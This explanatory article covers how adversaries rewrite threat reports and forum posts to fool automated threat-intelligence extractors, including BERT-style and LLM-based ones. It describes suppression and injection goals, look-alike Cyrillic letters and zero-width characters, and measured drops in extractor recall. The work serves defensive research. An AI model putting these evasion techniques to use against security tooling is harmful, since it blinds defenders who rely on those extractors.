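# How adversarial rewriting defeats automated extraction of cyber threat information, and what defends against it

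## How software extracts threat information from text

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their tools and their methods, which security teams collect to defend their networks. Much of it exists only as prose. Security companies publish reports on the intrusions they investigate, researchers post findings on social media, and criminals trade malicious software and stolen data on underground forums, which often admit only vetted members. *What are the attackers doing now?* (Rahman, Mahdavi-Hezaveh and Williams, 2021) surveyed 64 studies of automatic CTI extraction and found that almost 90% of them drew on forums, threat reports, social media or online news.

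Nobody can read all of this, so security teams use extractors: programs that turn threat text into structured data, whether by fixed patterns, with a trained classifier or with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Attackers have an obvious interest in what these programs miss. Adversarial rewriting means changing a text so that an extractor errs while a human reader still finds it plausible and takes the same meaning from it. Whether a given change works depends on what the extractor does with an honest text, and a short invented report is enough to follow that through:

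> In March, staff at Example Freight received an email with an invoice attached. Opening the invoice installed PaleHeron, a program that writes itself into a Registry run key so that it starts at every logon. PaleHeron records what the user types. It sends the recordings to 192.0.2[.]44, the server that also issues its commands. The installer's SHA-256 hash is e3b0c44298fc1c149afbf4c8996fb92427ae41e4649b934ca495991b7852b855.

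The company and the malware do not exist, the address comes from a block reserved for documentation, and the hash is that of an empty file. (The Registry is the settings database of Windows. A run key is a list in it of programs to start when a user logs on.)

The address and the hash are indicators of compromise, traces of an attack that a firewall or virus scanner can look for directly. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The rest of the report describes behaviour. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK, which gives each technique a stable identifier. Logging keystrokes, for example, is T1056.001. Research papers usually refer to such behaviour as "TTP", short for tactics, techniques and procedures. *What Are Adversaries Doing?* (Tamanna, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a review of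 80 studies, distinguishes the three by level of detail. The tactic is the attacker's aim (stealing passwords, say), the technique is the method (logging keystrokes), and the procedure is the way a particular program carries it out.

### Collection and the first filter

A crawler visits a list of websites, feeds and forums, downloads the pages, strips out menus and adverts, and passes on the plain text with its source and date. Much of this text has nothing to do with attacks, so a relevance classifier estimates the probability that each article or post is about security. Text that scores below a chosen threshold goes no further. Mistakes do the most damage at this step, because wrongly rejecting a document keeps all of its information from the later steps.

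The invented report would easily pass the classifier because it contains words like "installed", "Registry" and "hash". A forum post offering PaleHeron for sale might consist of "fresh logger, all Windows, PM me", which gives the classifier far less evidence, and slang adds to the difficulty. At the other extreme, *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (2025) lists verbosity among the main obstacles to extraction, since many reports are very long and only a small portion holds information a defender could act on.

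### Patterns for indicators

The surviving text goes to a pattern matcher. A SHA-256 hash always has 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, so a programmer can write a rule that finds the hash in any report, in any language, whatever the surrounding sentence says. An ordinary internet address is nearly as regular, with four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots.

The address in the invented report breaks that rule because its last dot is in square brackets. Security writers add these brackets, a practice called defanging, to stop email programs and chat clients from turning the address into a live link. Clicking that link would connect the reader's machine to the attacker's server. Mail filters may also block a message that contains a known malicious address in its normal form. The defanged address is still legible to people, but an extractor has to restore the normal form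 before it can match it. Writers follow several defanging conventions, so even honest threat reports contain small, deliberate distortions that every extractor must tolerate. The matcher then passes on a list with each indicator's type, restored value and position in the text.

An extraction rule cannot identify the role an indicator plays, so it would also pick up the victim's own address or the security company's. Tamanna and colleagues describe indicators as often short-lived, because attackers adapt and change their infrastructure. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of LLMs in the teams that monitor networks for attacks, adds that indicators are easy to evade and carry little context. Changing a single byte of PaleHeron's installer would give it a new hash, whereas giving up keystroke logging would defeat the program's purpose.

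Techniques are therefore more useful to a defender, but they have no fixed written form. "Records what the user types" and "captures keyboard input" describe the same technique without sharing a word. No rule based on character patterns covers both, so the extractor needs some representation of what words mean, or at least of which words tend to occur together.

### Tokens and labels

Named entity recognition (NER) marks the spans of a text that name things of given types, such as malware or organisations. The software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Common words stay whole, and rare ones fall apart into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A name as new as PaleHeron is in no vocabulary, so it might become "Pale" and "Heron". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token itself and on the tokens around it, and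 then assigns each token a label. In the usual scheme B marks the beginning of a name, I its continuation and O everything outside a name:

| Token | Opening | the | invoice | installed | Pale | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | O | O | O | O | B-Malware | I-Malware |

To choose a label, the model computes one score z for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

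p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the scores for "Pale" are 4 for B-Malware, 1 for B-Organisation and 0 for O, ignoring the other labels. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the model outputs B-Malware. The model learns its scoring from sentences that people have labelled by hand. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the human labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those labels more probable.

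PaleHeron appeared in none of those training sentences, so a model has to identify it as malware from the surrounding words, such as the verb "installed" and the phrase "a program that". It can therefore make mistakes when those words change.

NER outputs a list of typed names, here Example Freight as an organisation and PaleHeron as malware. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) points out that such a list falls short of what analysts want. A report may compare PaleHeron with an older program that played no part in the intrusion. A correct tagger marks both names, although only PaleHeron belongs in the record. Analysts also need the malware listed once per report, however often its name occurs.

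### From names to relations and techniques

Relation extraction finds links between pairs of names and indicators that earlier steps marked in the text, such as (PaleHeron, communicates with, 192.0.2.44). The sentence that supports this link begins with "It", so the software must first work out that "It" means PaleHeron.

Mapping to ATT&CK is harder. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field for the USENIX Security conference, sorts the existing methods into three families. Rule-based pipelines, the oldest, reduce words to their dictionary forms, parse the sentence and search for particular combinations of words. For example, they map the verb "modify" with the object "Windows Registry" to T1112, Modify Registry. (*SoK* classes these pipelines as "NER", using the term more broadly than above.) *Towards Automated Classification of Attackers' TTPs by combining NLP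 with ML Techniques* (2022) describes an early example, TTPDrill, which uses a threat vocabulary that its makers compiled by hand. Classifiers, the second family, learn from labelled sentences. Many build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on its close relative RoBERTa. TTPHunter, for instance, uses RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a vector, then scores that vector against every technique it was trained on. Generative methods give an LLM the sentence and an instruction, and the LLM outputs the technique number.

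Any of these can stumble on the way reports are written. One sentence may describe several techniques or none. *TRACE-CTI* (2026), a proposal for checking extracted techniques, observes that the evidence for a single behaviour may be spread over several sentences, which hurts a system that looks at one sentence at a time. *CTI2TTP* (2026) adds the gap between the working language of reports and the official wording of ATT&CK definitions. The invented report supports five techniques, and a plausible extractor might return four:

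| Passage | Correct technique | Extractor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| email with an invoice attached | T1566.001, Spearphishing Attachment | T1566.001 |
| opening the invoice installed PaleHeron | T1204.002, Malicious File | nothing |
| writes itself into a Registry run key | T1547.001, Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder | T1112, Modify Registry |
| records what the user types | T1056.001, Keylogging | T1056.001 |
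| sends the recordings to the server that issues its commands | T1041, Exfiltration Over C2 Channel | T1041 |

The software then combines the indicators, names, relations and techniques into one record. The common format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a machine-readable language that represents threats as a graph. PaleHeron becomes a node with edges to its server and to the techniques it uses. Other programs can act on this record directly, for example by adding the server's address to a blocklist. An LLM can also do several of these steps in a single request. SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* explores this way of turning a report's narrative into structured data.

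Finally, an analyst reviews the record, ideally with the supporting sentence beside each entry. *TRACE-CTI* argues that this check is necessary even when a system scores well, because average performance does not show whether an individual output can be trusted. Reviewers can catch wrong entries more easily than missing ones. An analyst may notice the wrong T1112 while reading the record, but will find the missing T1204.002 only by going back to the report.

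### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers describe how well an extractor did. Precision is the share of extracted items that are right. Recall is the share of true items that the extractor found. In the table above the extractor returned four techniques, three of them correct, so its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The report contained five, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

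F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An extractor therefore cannot get a good F1 by listing every technique in the catalogue, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, or by returning only the technique with the highest confidence score.

There are two ways to combine results over a whole test set. Micro-F1 pools all the items and computes one score. Macro-F1 computes a score for each technique and averages them, so a technique with one example in the test set counts as much as one with two hundred. The choice matters a good deal in this field because techniques typically have few examples. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity*, found that more than a third of the sub-techniques in one common test set had a single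 example each.

### How well extractors do on unaltered text

Published scores vary so much that they are hard to use. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* reports one system with an F1 of 0.982 for classifying techniques and 0.859 for named entity recognition (NER). *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2025) compared NER methods on five threat-intelligence datasets. On one of them, LADDER, the best micro-F1 was 0.759, achieved by a model that its developers had optimised for that dataset. The studies use different data, lists of techniques and rules for what counts as correct.

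Büchel and colleagues set out to remove those differences. They identified 16 basic language-processing methods in about 40 papers, re-implemented them all and ran them in one framework. They trained and tested the methods on TRAM2 and AnnoCTR, two public collections of real threat reports in which people had assigned ATT&CK techniques to the text. They ran two kinds of test. In the closed-set test, the possible techniques are known beforehand, which is how most papers evaluate their own systems. In the open-set test, any technique in the ATT&CK catalogue may appear, and nobody may tune a model to the test data. Security teams face the open-set situation in practice because attackers do not limit themselves to the techniques in a training set.

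On the closed set, fine-tuned LLMs and BERT-style classifiers did best. Büchel and colleagues stress that their experiments are meant for comparing approaches and that the absolute values matter less. *Making the Most of Fragmented Supervision for Sentence-to-TTP Mapping*, an anonymous manuscript with some tables still unfilled, divides methods the same way and gives a rough idea of absolute performance. Its best classifier reached an F1 of 0.67 on TRAM and 0.57 on AnnoCTR, and a fine-tuned LLM reached 0.64 and 0.48. These baselines come from a draft and deserve caution, but they are far below 0.98.

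On the open set the order reversed. As the list of possible techniques grew, performance generally fell, and the old rule-based pipelines came out ahead of both the classifiers and the LLM. (The authors' slides name AnnoCTR as the test data for this comparison, while the appendix to their code names TRAM2.)

The main cause seems to be a shortage of examples. A classifier learns a technique from labelled sentences, but according to the draft manuscript, TRAM covers only 50 techniques and AnnoCTR 130, while ATT&CK contains 835 technique descriptions. An ordinary classifier cannot output a technique that was missing from its training data. A rule-based pipeline needs no labelled sentences because its builder can take search terms from ATT&CK's descriptions, which gives it something to look for with every technique. This broader coverage brings false detections, which increased in the experiments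 when extra components raised the recall of such pipelines.

The shortage of labelled examples also affects LLMs, even though they have already read so much text. In these experiments they performed best after fine-tuning, which requires labelled examples, and adding artificially varied examples did not replace good data. Without fine-tuning, the model sometimes fell into a loop and printed every technique number, which raised recall and lowered precision. Giving it whole documents with retrieved reference material worked less well than giving it single sentences.

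Büchel and colleagues got this result with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and larger models do better. Meng and colleagues tested several larger models on sentences from real reports that experts had labelled. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, reached a macro-F1 of 0.347 with no task-specific training. TTPXHunter, a trained classifier, scored 0.883 on short example sentences like those it had learned from, but only 0.313 on the experts' longer ones. The ranking of LLMs below trained classifiers therefore probably does not hold for large models on unfamiliar text. Meng and colleagues did not test the rule-based pipelines, so we don't know whether those would still score highest. Even 0.347 is a poor score, and they had already simplified the task by merging all sub-techniques into their parent entries.

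Büchel and colleagues describe a performance limit that existing approaches seem unable to overcome so far. More data might raise it, but part of the problem is the labels themselves. Their example is the pair confused in the table above, T1547.001 and T1112. Both involve changes to the Registry, but they differ in the attacker's purpose, which a single sentence often leaves out. Human experts have the same difficulty. Meng and colleagues report that when two annotators of AnnoCTR listed the techniques in the same documents, their lists agreed with an F1 of 0.54. A program that reproduced one annotator's choices perfectly would therefore score 0.54 against the other. Meng and colleagues also cite a study by Virkud and colleagues of three major vendors of endpoint security software, which found that the vendors' technique labels did not overlap at all for 51% of the malicious items that all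 three had detected.

This disagreement affects how to interpret any experiment on rewritten text. An extractor that misses a technique in an altered report may well have missed it in the original too, so only a comparison of the two versions can show whether the rewriting caused the miss. Büchel and colleagues conclude that current approaches are too unreliable for everyday use without supervision. They recommend a high-recall rule-based system to assist analysts, and a fine-tuned classifier where a team knows in advance which techniques it is looking for.

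## What an adversary can change and how damage is measured

Someone who sells PaleHeron on a forum can word the advertisement freely, as long as buyers still understand it. Defenders write the report on the intrusion at Example Freight from the logs and files that the attack left behind, so the attacker doesn't control its wording. Researchers who rewrite such a report in an experiment therefore need to explain how the rewritten version would reach an extractor.

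### Who controls the text

An adversary who posts on forums or social media controls every word of the post. The only constraint is clarity, since a post that confuses the extractor may also confuse the adversary's customers.

Reports are harder for an adversary to change. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who produce and share threat intelligence at five organisations. The practitioners described largely manual work. Analysts separate the attacker's traces from ordinary activity, match the behaviour to ATT&CK, remove details that would identify the victim and convert the result into a sharing format. The attacker may have chosen some of the words in the evidence, such as file names or the text of a ransom note, but the analyst decides what to write about them.

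An adversary can change a report's wording by altering a copy. At least one kind of security material is copied heavily. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,853 public repositories of YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising malware files, and found 8.4 million rule occurrences, the vast majority of them duplicates. If written reports circulate in a similar way, an extractor may well collect a report from a source other than its original publisher.

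An adversary who compromised a feed, a stream of intelligence that subscribers' software reads automatically, would reach more victims at once. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026), which proposes a more robust extractor, assumes this kind of adversary, who changes a report before it enters the extraction software. The software treats the report as its trusted main input.

An attacker can publish a false report without breaking into any system, but the attack works only if someone believes the report. Vasan and colleagues say that recipients check that shared intelligence is authentic before using it. Some systems also collect only from a list of trusted sources, but *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) points out that such lists are hard to keep current and that an attacker may compromise a listed source.

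### Goals and knowledge

An adversary may want the extractor to miss something or to accept something false. The first goal is suppression. PaleHeron's author, for example, would like the record to omit T1056.001, the entry for keystroke logging, so that nobody looks for that behaviour. The second goal is injection, where an adversary wants the record to include a technique that PaleHeron never used. Analysts then search for behaviour that isn't there, and a database that other programs rely on contains a false entry. Shafee and colleagues use "evasion" to mean getting irrelevant text past a relevance classifier, which is injection in the sense used here. Elsewhere in computer security, "evasion" usually means escaping detection, so it's worth checking which meaning a paper uses.

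An attack also depends on what the adversary knows about the extractor. Shafee and colleagues divide this knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, the objective that training optimises and the finished model's parameters. An attacker with full access (a "white-box" attacker) has all five and can calculate which small change to the text would most increase the model's error. A "black-box" attacker has direct access to none of them, but can train a substitute model on similar public data and look for text that fools it, hoping that the same text also fools the real target.

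Attacks described as "black-box" differ greatly in how much feedback the adversary gets. Jin and Shin's adversary knows only what kind of system it is attacking. Shafee and colleagues could see the target classifier's answers, and they revised their method until the classifier accepted more than 80% of the fake texts. A forum seller can't normally see what a private company's extractor produced from a post. But some extractors are available for anyone to download, including the five that Santagati (2024) tested in *VICTIM*. A defender who runs one of these unmodified has given the adversary nearly full access.

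### The problem stated formally

Let x be the original text, x′ the altered text, f(x) the set of items that the extractor returns for x, and Y the set of correct items. The adversary looks for an x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), subject to M(x, x′) ≥ μ and F(x′) ≥ φ

M measures how much of the original meaning survives, and F measures how naturally the new text reads. The researcher chooses the thresholds μ and φ.

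A changed output is not necessarily a worse one. The extractor in the earlier example missed T1204.002, the technique in which a user opens a malicious file. A rewrite that led it to find T1204.002 would satisfy the formula and improve the record. The two goals need stricter conditions:

- Suppression: some correct item y (y ∈ Y) is in f(x) but not in f(x′).
- Injection: some incorrect item y (y ∉ Y) is in f(x′) but not in f(x).

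Even these conditions can mislead when the extractor is an LLM, because an LLM may give different answers to the same text. Unless the extractor is run several times on the original text, this variation can be mistaken for a successful attack.

When the attacker has full access to the model, searching for x′ resembles training in reverse, because the attacker holds the model fixed and adjusts the text to increase the model's error. Shafee and colleagues distinguish between searching for the text that the model gets wrong with the most confidence, which usually requires large changes, and searching for the smallest change that causes any error.

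The meaning constraint suits suppression better than injection. If an adversary adds the sentence "PaleHeron also deletes the company's backups", the report's meaning changes, and an extractor that records the deletion of backups has read it correctly. Jin and Shin tie Y to the original incident, so a technique that played no part in the incident counts as an error whatever the altered report claims. That is reasonable, but it tests whether the extractor can judge if a claim has support, which is a different ability from reading the report correctly. The text alone may not contain enough information to identify a well-written lie.

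### Checking that the meaning survived

Neither M nor F has an exact measure. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed a widely used set of constraints, which *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarizes as semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion. The altered text must keep the original meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay similar to the original at the character level and not look out of place in its context. For example, a Shakespearean synonym in an academic paper can preserve a sentence's meaning but still reveal that the text was altered. The overlap constraint suits misspellings but not paraphrases, since a thorough paraphrase may share few characters with the original.

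The usual automatic test of meaning is embedding similarity. A language model converts each text into a vector, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Identical directions give 1 and perpendicular ones give 0. The researcher accepts a rewrite if the score exceeds a threshold, say 0.8.

Similarity scores can mislead in both directions. Texts with the same topic and vocabulary tend to score well even if they disagree on the facts that matter. If somebody replaces PaleHeron's server address with 198.51.100.7, nearly every word of the report stays the same, but a firewall will block the wrong machine. In a more extreme case, Shafee and colleagues used fake posts that imitated real security posts but were designed to lose their security meaning. Their average similarity to real posts was still 0.62, with most scores between 0.5 and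 0.8.

Good paraphrases can also get low similarity scores. *PTEB* (2025), a test of embedding models, had LLMs paraphrase the test sentences and found that performance dropped more with LLMs that changed more of the wording. Some of the heavier paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would explain part of the drop. A robustness test that uses a similarity threshold could discard the rewrites that change the most wording, which are probably the most likely to defeat an extractor, and so overstate the extractor's robustness.

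An LLM can instead rate whether two texts mean the same thing. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of adversarial paraphrases of image-related prompts, checked an LLM judge against 310 pairs that its authors had annotated by hand. The judge had low precision, accepting many pairs as paraphrases that the annotators had rejected, mostly among those it scored 5. Some of the altered prompts were so long or abstract that they resembled riddles.

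Human judges are the better standard, but their usefulness depends heavily on what researchers ask them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* suggests showing judges a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and asking which ones a computer has changed. An altered text passes if the share of judges who flag it is no higher than a chosen threshold, ε. Judges who guess will flag about half of all texts, so researchers need to compare the result with how often judges flag unaltered texts.

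A rewritten text can read naturally and still lose the original meaning. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), annotators compared altered abstracts of academic papers with the originals and scored the meaning as completely different (0), partly different (1) or the same (2). The output of PAIR, an existing attack that uses an LLM to write its text, was moderately fluent but did not keep the original meaning. An experiment that measured only fluency would have counted those texts as valid.

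*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) measures meaning indirectly. Participants classify both the original and altered texts, and a statistical difference in accuracy between the two indicates that many of the alterations changed the correct answer. The originals are a necessary control because people misclassify ordinary texts too. The study treats suspicion, grammatical errors, and the ability to spot the altered words as separate aspects of naturalness.

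Rewritten threat reports are harder to evaluate because the judge has to be an expert. A lay reader might accept "changes the Registry" as a paraphrase of "writes itself into a Registry run key", although the paraphrase no longer supports the technique label T1547.001. Experts often disagree about technique labels, and a study can also ask them the wrong question. Shafee and colleagues told their three analysts that every text was fake and asked which ones resembled security writing, so the answers don't show whether an analyst at work would have believed the texts.

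### When the correct answer moves with the text

For a relevance classifier, each text has one correct label, and most small edits don't change it. The report about PaleHeron is still a security text after an adversary replaces a few words with synonyms, so the classifier is wrong if it then labels the report irrelevant.

With NER, an edit can change what the correct labels ought to be:

| Altered sentence | Correct answer | What a different output means |
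|---|---|---|
| Opening the invoice set up PaleHeron | PaleHeron, malware | The model has made an error |
| Opening the invoice installed AshHeron | AshHeron, malware | Returning the new name is correct |
| Opening the invoice installed the program | No malware name | Returning nothing is correct |

In the first row, only the context has changed, so a direct comparison with the original is fair. In the second, the name has been replaced with another of the same type, so the sentence now blames a different program. A carelessly written evaluation script could count the last row as a perfect suppression attack, because PaleHeron is missing from the output, even though it is also missing from the rewritten sentence.

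Counting changed labels is therefore not enough to measure damage. The researcher must either prevent the edits from changing names or relabel each altered text correctly. Relabeling also requires realigning the labels with the text, because an added word shifts every later label by one position and a respelled name may split into a different number of tokens.

The same edit can be harmless for one step of the software and harmful for another. Shafee and colleagues made some of their texts by swapping names for others of the same type, such as one product for another. A relevance classifier should still accept the edited text as security text, and the NER model should return the new product name. Both models would then have worked correctly, but the record would contain a false statement about that product.

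Extracting techniques from a whole report avoids the alignment problem because the answer is a set of techniques without positions. Jin and Shin can therefore keep the correct set fixed while they change the report. For suppression, this is fair only if the evidence for each technique survives the rewrite. If a paraphrase changes "records what the user types" to the vaguer "monitors the user", an extractor that no longer returns T1056.001 may be right, but the experiment will count the omission as a failure.

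### What an attack success rate measures

Most studies boil their results down to an attack success rate, but they define it differently. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 true techniques. An extractor finds 60 of them in the original text and 45 after rewriting. Santagati prints this formula:

attack success rate = 1 − (true positives after the attack / all true items)

Suppose an extractor finds 60 of 100 techniques before an attack and 45 after it. The attack removed 15 of the 60 techniques the extractor had found, or 25%. Calculating the damage as 1 − 45/100 gives 55%, because it also counts the 40 techniques the extractor missed before the attack.

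| Measure | After the attack | With no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − true positives / all true items | 55% | 40% |
| Share of earlier finds lost | 25% | 0% |
| Fall in recall | 15 percentage points | 0 |

The printed formula is 1 minus recall, so it mixes the effect of the attack with the weakness of the extractor. An extractor that drops from finding 90 of 100 items to finding 60 gets the same 40% as one that finds 60 both before and after the attack. Santagati's results seem to be calculated instead as the share of previously found items that were lost. His tables give a success rate of 0 for an extractor whose recall stayed at 0.370, where the printed formula would give about 63%.

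The 25% figure also assumes that all 45 techniques found after the rewriting were among the original 60. If the rewriting had hidden 20 of the original techniques and happened to expose 5 others, the total would still be 45, but a third of the original finds would be gone. Only an item-by-item comparison of the two outputs can distinguish these cases.

Precision can improve during a successful attack. Suppose the extractor returned 60 correct and 20 wrong techniques before the rewriting, and 45 correct and 5 wrong after it. Its precision rises from 0.75 to 0.90, and its F1 falls only from 0.67 to 0.60, although it loses a quarter of its correct finds. Jin and Shin therefore judge suppression mainly by recall and injection mainly by precision.

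The success rate also depends on the unit of counting. If the 100 techniques come from ten reports and each report loses at least one, a researcher who counts a report as defeated when any technique is missing can claim a success rate of 100%. Shafee and colleagues define success rate as the false positive rate, the share of fake, non-security texts that a relevance classifier accepts. Their figure cannot be directly compared with a figure for lost techniques.

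Definitions differ just as much in research on LLM agents, programs in which an LLM takes actions by itself. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), on agents that analyse databases, sets a separate threshold for each attack goal. An attack meant to waste resources, for example, succeeds if a request uses more than five times as many as a normal one. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) is stricter and counts only runs in which the intended harm occurs. To meet this standard, an extraction study would have to trace a missing technique to an intrusion that a defender failed to notice.

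*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines success rates for jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, and separates the true criterion of success from the judge that applies it in practice. For extractors, suppression would truly succeed if the text still supported a technique but the software no longer extracted it. In practice, a script compares the output with somebody's labels, which are disputable. An attack success rate of a few per cent on ATT&CK techniques could easily be noise from those labels.

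### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Shafee and colleagues write that confirmed poisoning of CTI platforms by adversaries "is rarely disclosed publicly". Such poisoning may be rare, victims may not disclose it, or it may go unnoticed, and public evidence doesn't show which.

They do report related deceptions. Criminals and scammers on forums have repeatedly claimed large data breaches or offered "fresh" stolen data that turned out to be invented or recycled from old leaks. News outlets or feeds often repeated these claims before anyone had verified them, and defenders wasted effort on them. The effect was the same as injection, but the sellers were probably after buyers' money and could get it with a plain lie, without wording designed to fool software.

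Jin and Shin's leading example of adversarial manipulation is Olympic Destroyer, malware used in a 2018 operation that researchers attribute to the Sandworm group. Its makers built it to resemble samples from another group, Lazarus, so that investigators would blame Lazarus. The false flag was in the malware, not in any report. If an analyst had been fooled and written that Lazarus was responsible, an extractor that recorded "Lazarus" would have been accurate to the report. The case shows that attackers will make an effort to mislead the people who write threat intelligence, but it is not evidence that anyone has rewritten a report to mislead an extractor.

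Similar distortions arise without an adversary. Jin and Shin note that security companies used at least four names for the group behind the SolarWinds campaign (UNC2452, NOBELIUM, Dark Halo and SolarStorm) before they settled on a common attribution. Feeds combine material from unrelated incidents. Companies also differ in how closely they follow ATT&CK's wording, and Jin and Shin consider the resulting loss of recognisable cues indistinguishable from deliberate concealment. This makes real attacks difficult to confirm, because unusual wording may only reflect the author's style. It also means that an extractor that fails on a rewritten report is likely to fail on some honest ones.

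## Altered and invisible characters

The smallest rewrite changes a single character without changing how the text looks. This works because computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard for almost all modern text, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter a has code point 97. Cyrillic, the alphabet used for Russian and Ukrainian, has a letter that looks the same in most fonts, but its code point is 1072. A reader can't tell the two apart, but a program that compares code points treats them as unrelated characters.

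Other characters have a number but no visible shape. The zero-width space marks where words end in languages such as Thai, which puts no spaces between words. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect. *Character Model for the World Wide Web*, a guide from the web standards organisation W3C, explains that people often don't know whether a text contains such characters, so searches that should succeed fail for no visible reason.

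Misspellings are cruder. "PaelHeron" contains only ordinary Latin letters, and a reader will notice the slip but still know which program the writer means.

As early as 2020, Wolff and Wolff used look-alike letters against detectors of machine-written text. In *Bad Characters* (2022), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied the whole family of character-based attacks, including invisible control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. They found that one such change could noticeably worsen a vulnerable language model's output and that three could break most of the models they tested.

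### One name through the software

Suppose an adversary alters the name PaleHeron in three ways, and a defender searches for the original spelling:

| Version | On the screen | In the file | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PaleHeron | 9 Latin letters | Finds it |
| Cyrillic letter for the a | PaleHeron | 8 Latin letters, 1 Cyrillic | Misses it |
| Zero-width space after "Pale" | PaleHeron | 9 Latin letters, 1 invisible character | Misses it |
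| Two letters swapped | PaelHeron | 9 Latin letters in another order | Misses it |

An exact text search compares code points, so a single difference prevents a match. Rules for extracting indicators fail in the same way. The rule for a SHA-256 hash needs an unbroken run of 64 hexadecimal characters, so one Cyrillic letter or invisible character inside the hash hides it. An analyst who copies the altered hash into a search box will also find nothing.

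Some older classifiers use a fixed vocabulary and give each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the report and falls with the number of other reports that contain it. An altered word isn't in the vocabulary, so the classifier ignores it. If the adversary alters enough words, the classifier has almost none left to base its result on.

Models such as BERT split unfamiliar words into pieces, so they can process any word, but the pieces may be useless. "Installed" is common and probably a single token, which appeared near malware names thousands of times in the model's training data. If an attacker replaces the "a" with its Cyrillic lookalike, the word might split into "inst", a rare token for the Cyrillic letter, and "lled". The model learned little about that combination during training.

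The effect therefore depends on which words the adversary alters. If the adversary alters only the name "PaleHeron", the model may still label it as malware from the surrounding words. The database then stores the altered name as a second, unknown program. Altering "installed" as well removes some of the context the model could use to label the name.

Altered text can also take up more tokens. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, a Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a zero-width space three. Many tokenisers split rare sequences into single bytes, so one altered character can become several tokens. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) measured the effect on detectors of AI-written text that accept at most 512 tokens.

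That limit truncated 87.3% of the texts with look-alike letters and 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces, compared with 5.2% of the clean ones. The attacks were dense, with median edit rates above 96%. An extractor that works sentence by sentence would rarely reach the limit, but one that processes a whole report at once could miss the final pages.

### What VICTIM tested

Santagati measured these effects on threat reports in *VICTIM*, his master's thesis at the University of Padova. He collected 50 reports, listed their ATT&CK techniques by hand and ran five free extractors on the original and altered texts. rcATT counts words. TTPHunter, LADDER and TRAM use BERT or similar language models. AttacKG builds a graph of the behaviour in a report and compares it with templates for each technique.

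Each kind of change had a light and a heavy version. The light look-alike version could replace 20 of the 26 lowercase letters, mostly with accented or hooked relatives. The heavy one also covered capitals, digits and punctuation, and drew mainly on Cyrillic. For the zero-width attack, Santagati put one invisible character into every fifth word or into every word. Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1:

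| Extractor | Original | Look-alikes, light | Look-alikes, heavy | Zero-width, light | Zero-width, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttacKG | 0.197 / 0.238 / 0.198 | 0.324 / 0.127 / 0.161 | 0.366 / 0.085 / 0.129 | 0.197 / 0.238 / 0.198 | 0.202 / 0.245 / 0.204 |
| LADDER | 0.160 / 0.154 / 0.145 | 0.181 / 0.118 / 0.132 | 0.066 / 0.006 / 0.012 | 0.151 / 0.139 / 0.129 | 0.151 / 0.139 / 0.128 |
| rcATT | 0.231 / 0.150 / 0.139 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.171 / 0.069 / 0.081 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
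| TRAM | 0.371 / 0.370 / 0.342 | 0.358 / 0.272 / 0.279 | 0.333 / 0.064 / 0.099 | 0.371 / 0.370 / 0.342 | 0.371 / 0.370 / 0.342 |
| TTPHunter | 0.453 / 0.294 / 0.325 | 0.426 / 0.147 / 0.203 | 0.021 / 0.002 / 0.004 | 0.451 / 0.275 / 0.313 | 0.451 / 0.275 / 0.313 |

The extractors performed poorly even on the original reports. TRAM, which had the best recall, missed almost two thirds of the techniques. Santagati attributes the low scores partly to his attempt to list every technique, however subtle.

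Heavy substitution of look-alike characters cut the recall of all five extraction tools by more than half. TTPHunter lost 99% of its recall, LADDER 96%, TRAM 83% and AttacKG 64%, while rcATT found nothing.

Santagati describes the light version as less frequent, but his code replaces each eligible letter with a probability of one half in both versions. "Installed" has eight eligible letters, so it stays intact in about one of every 2⁸ = 256 occurrences. That is enough to explain why rcATT, which depends on whole words, scored zero even on the light version. The other four lost between 23% and 50% of their recall. Some BERT models remove accents before they split the text into tokens, which would undo many of the light substitutions but few of the Cyrillic ones, and may account for part of the gap between the two versions.

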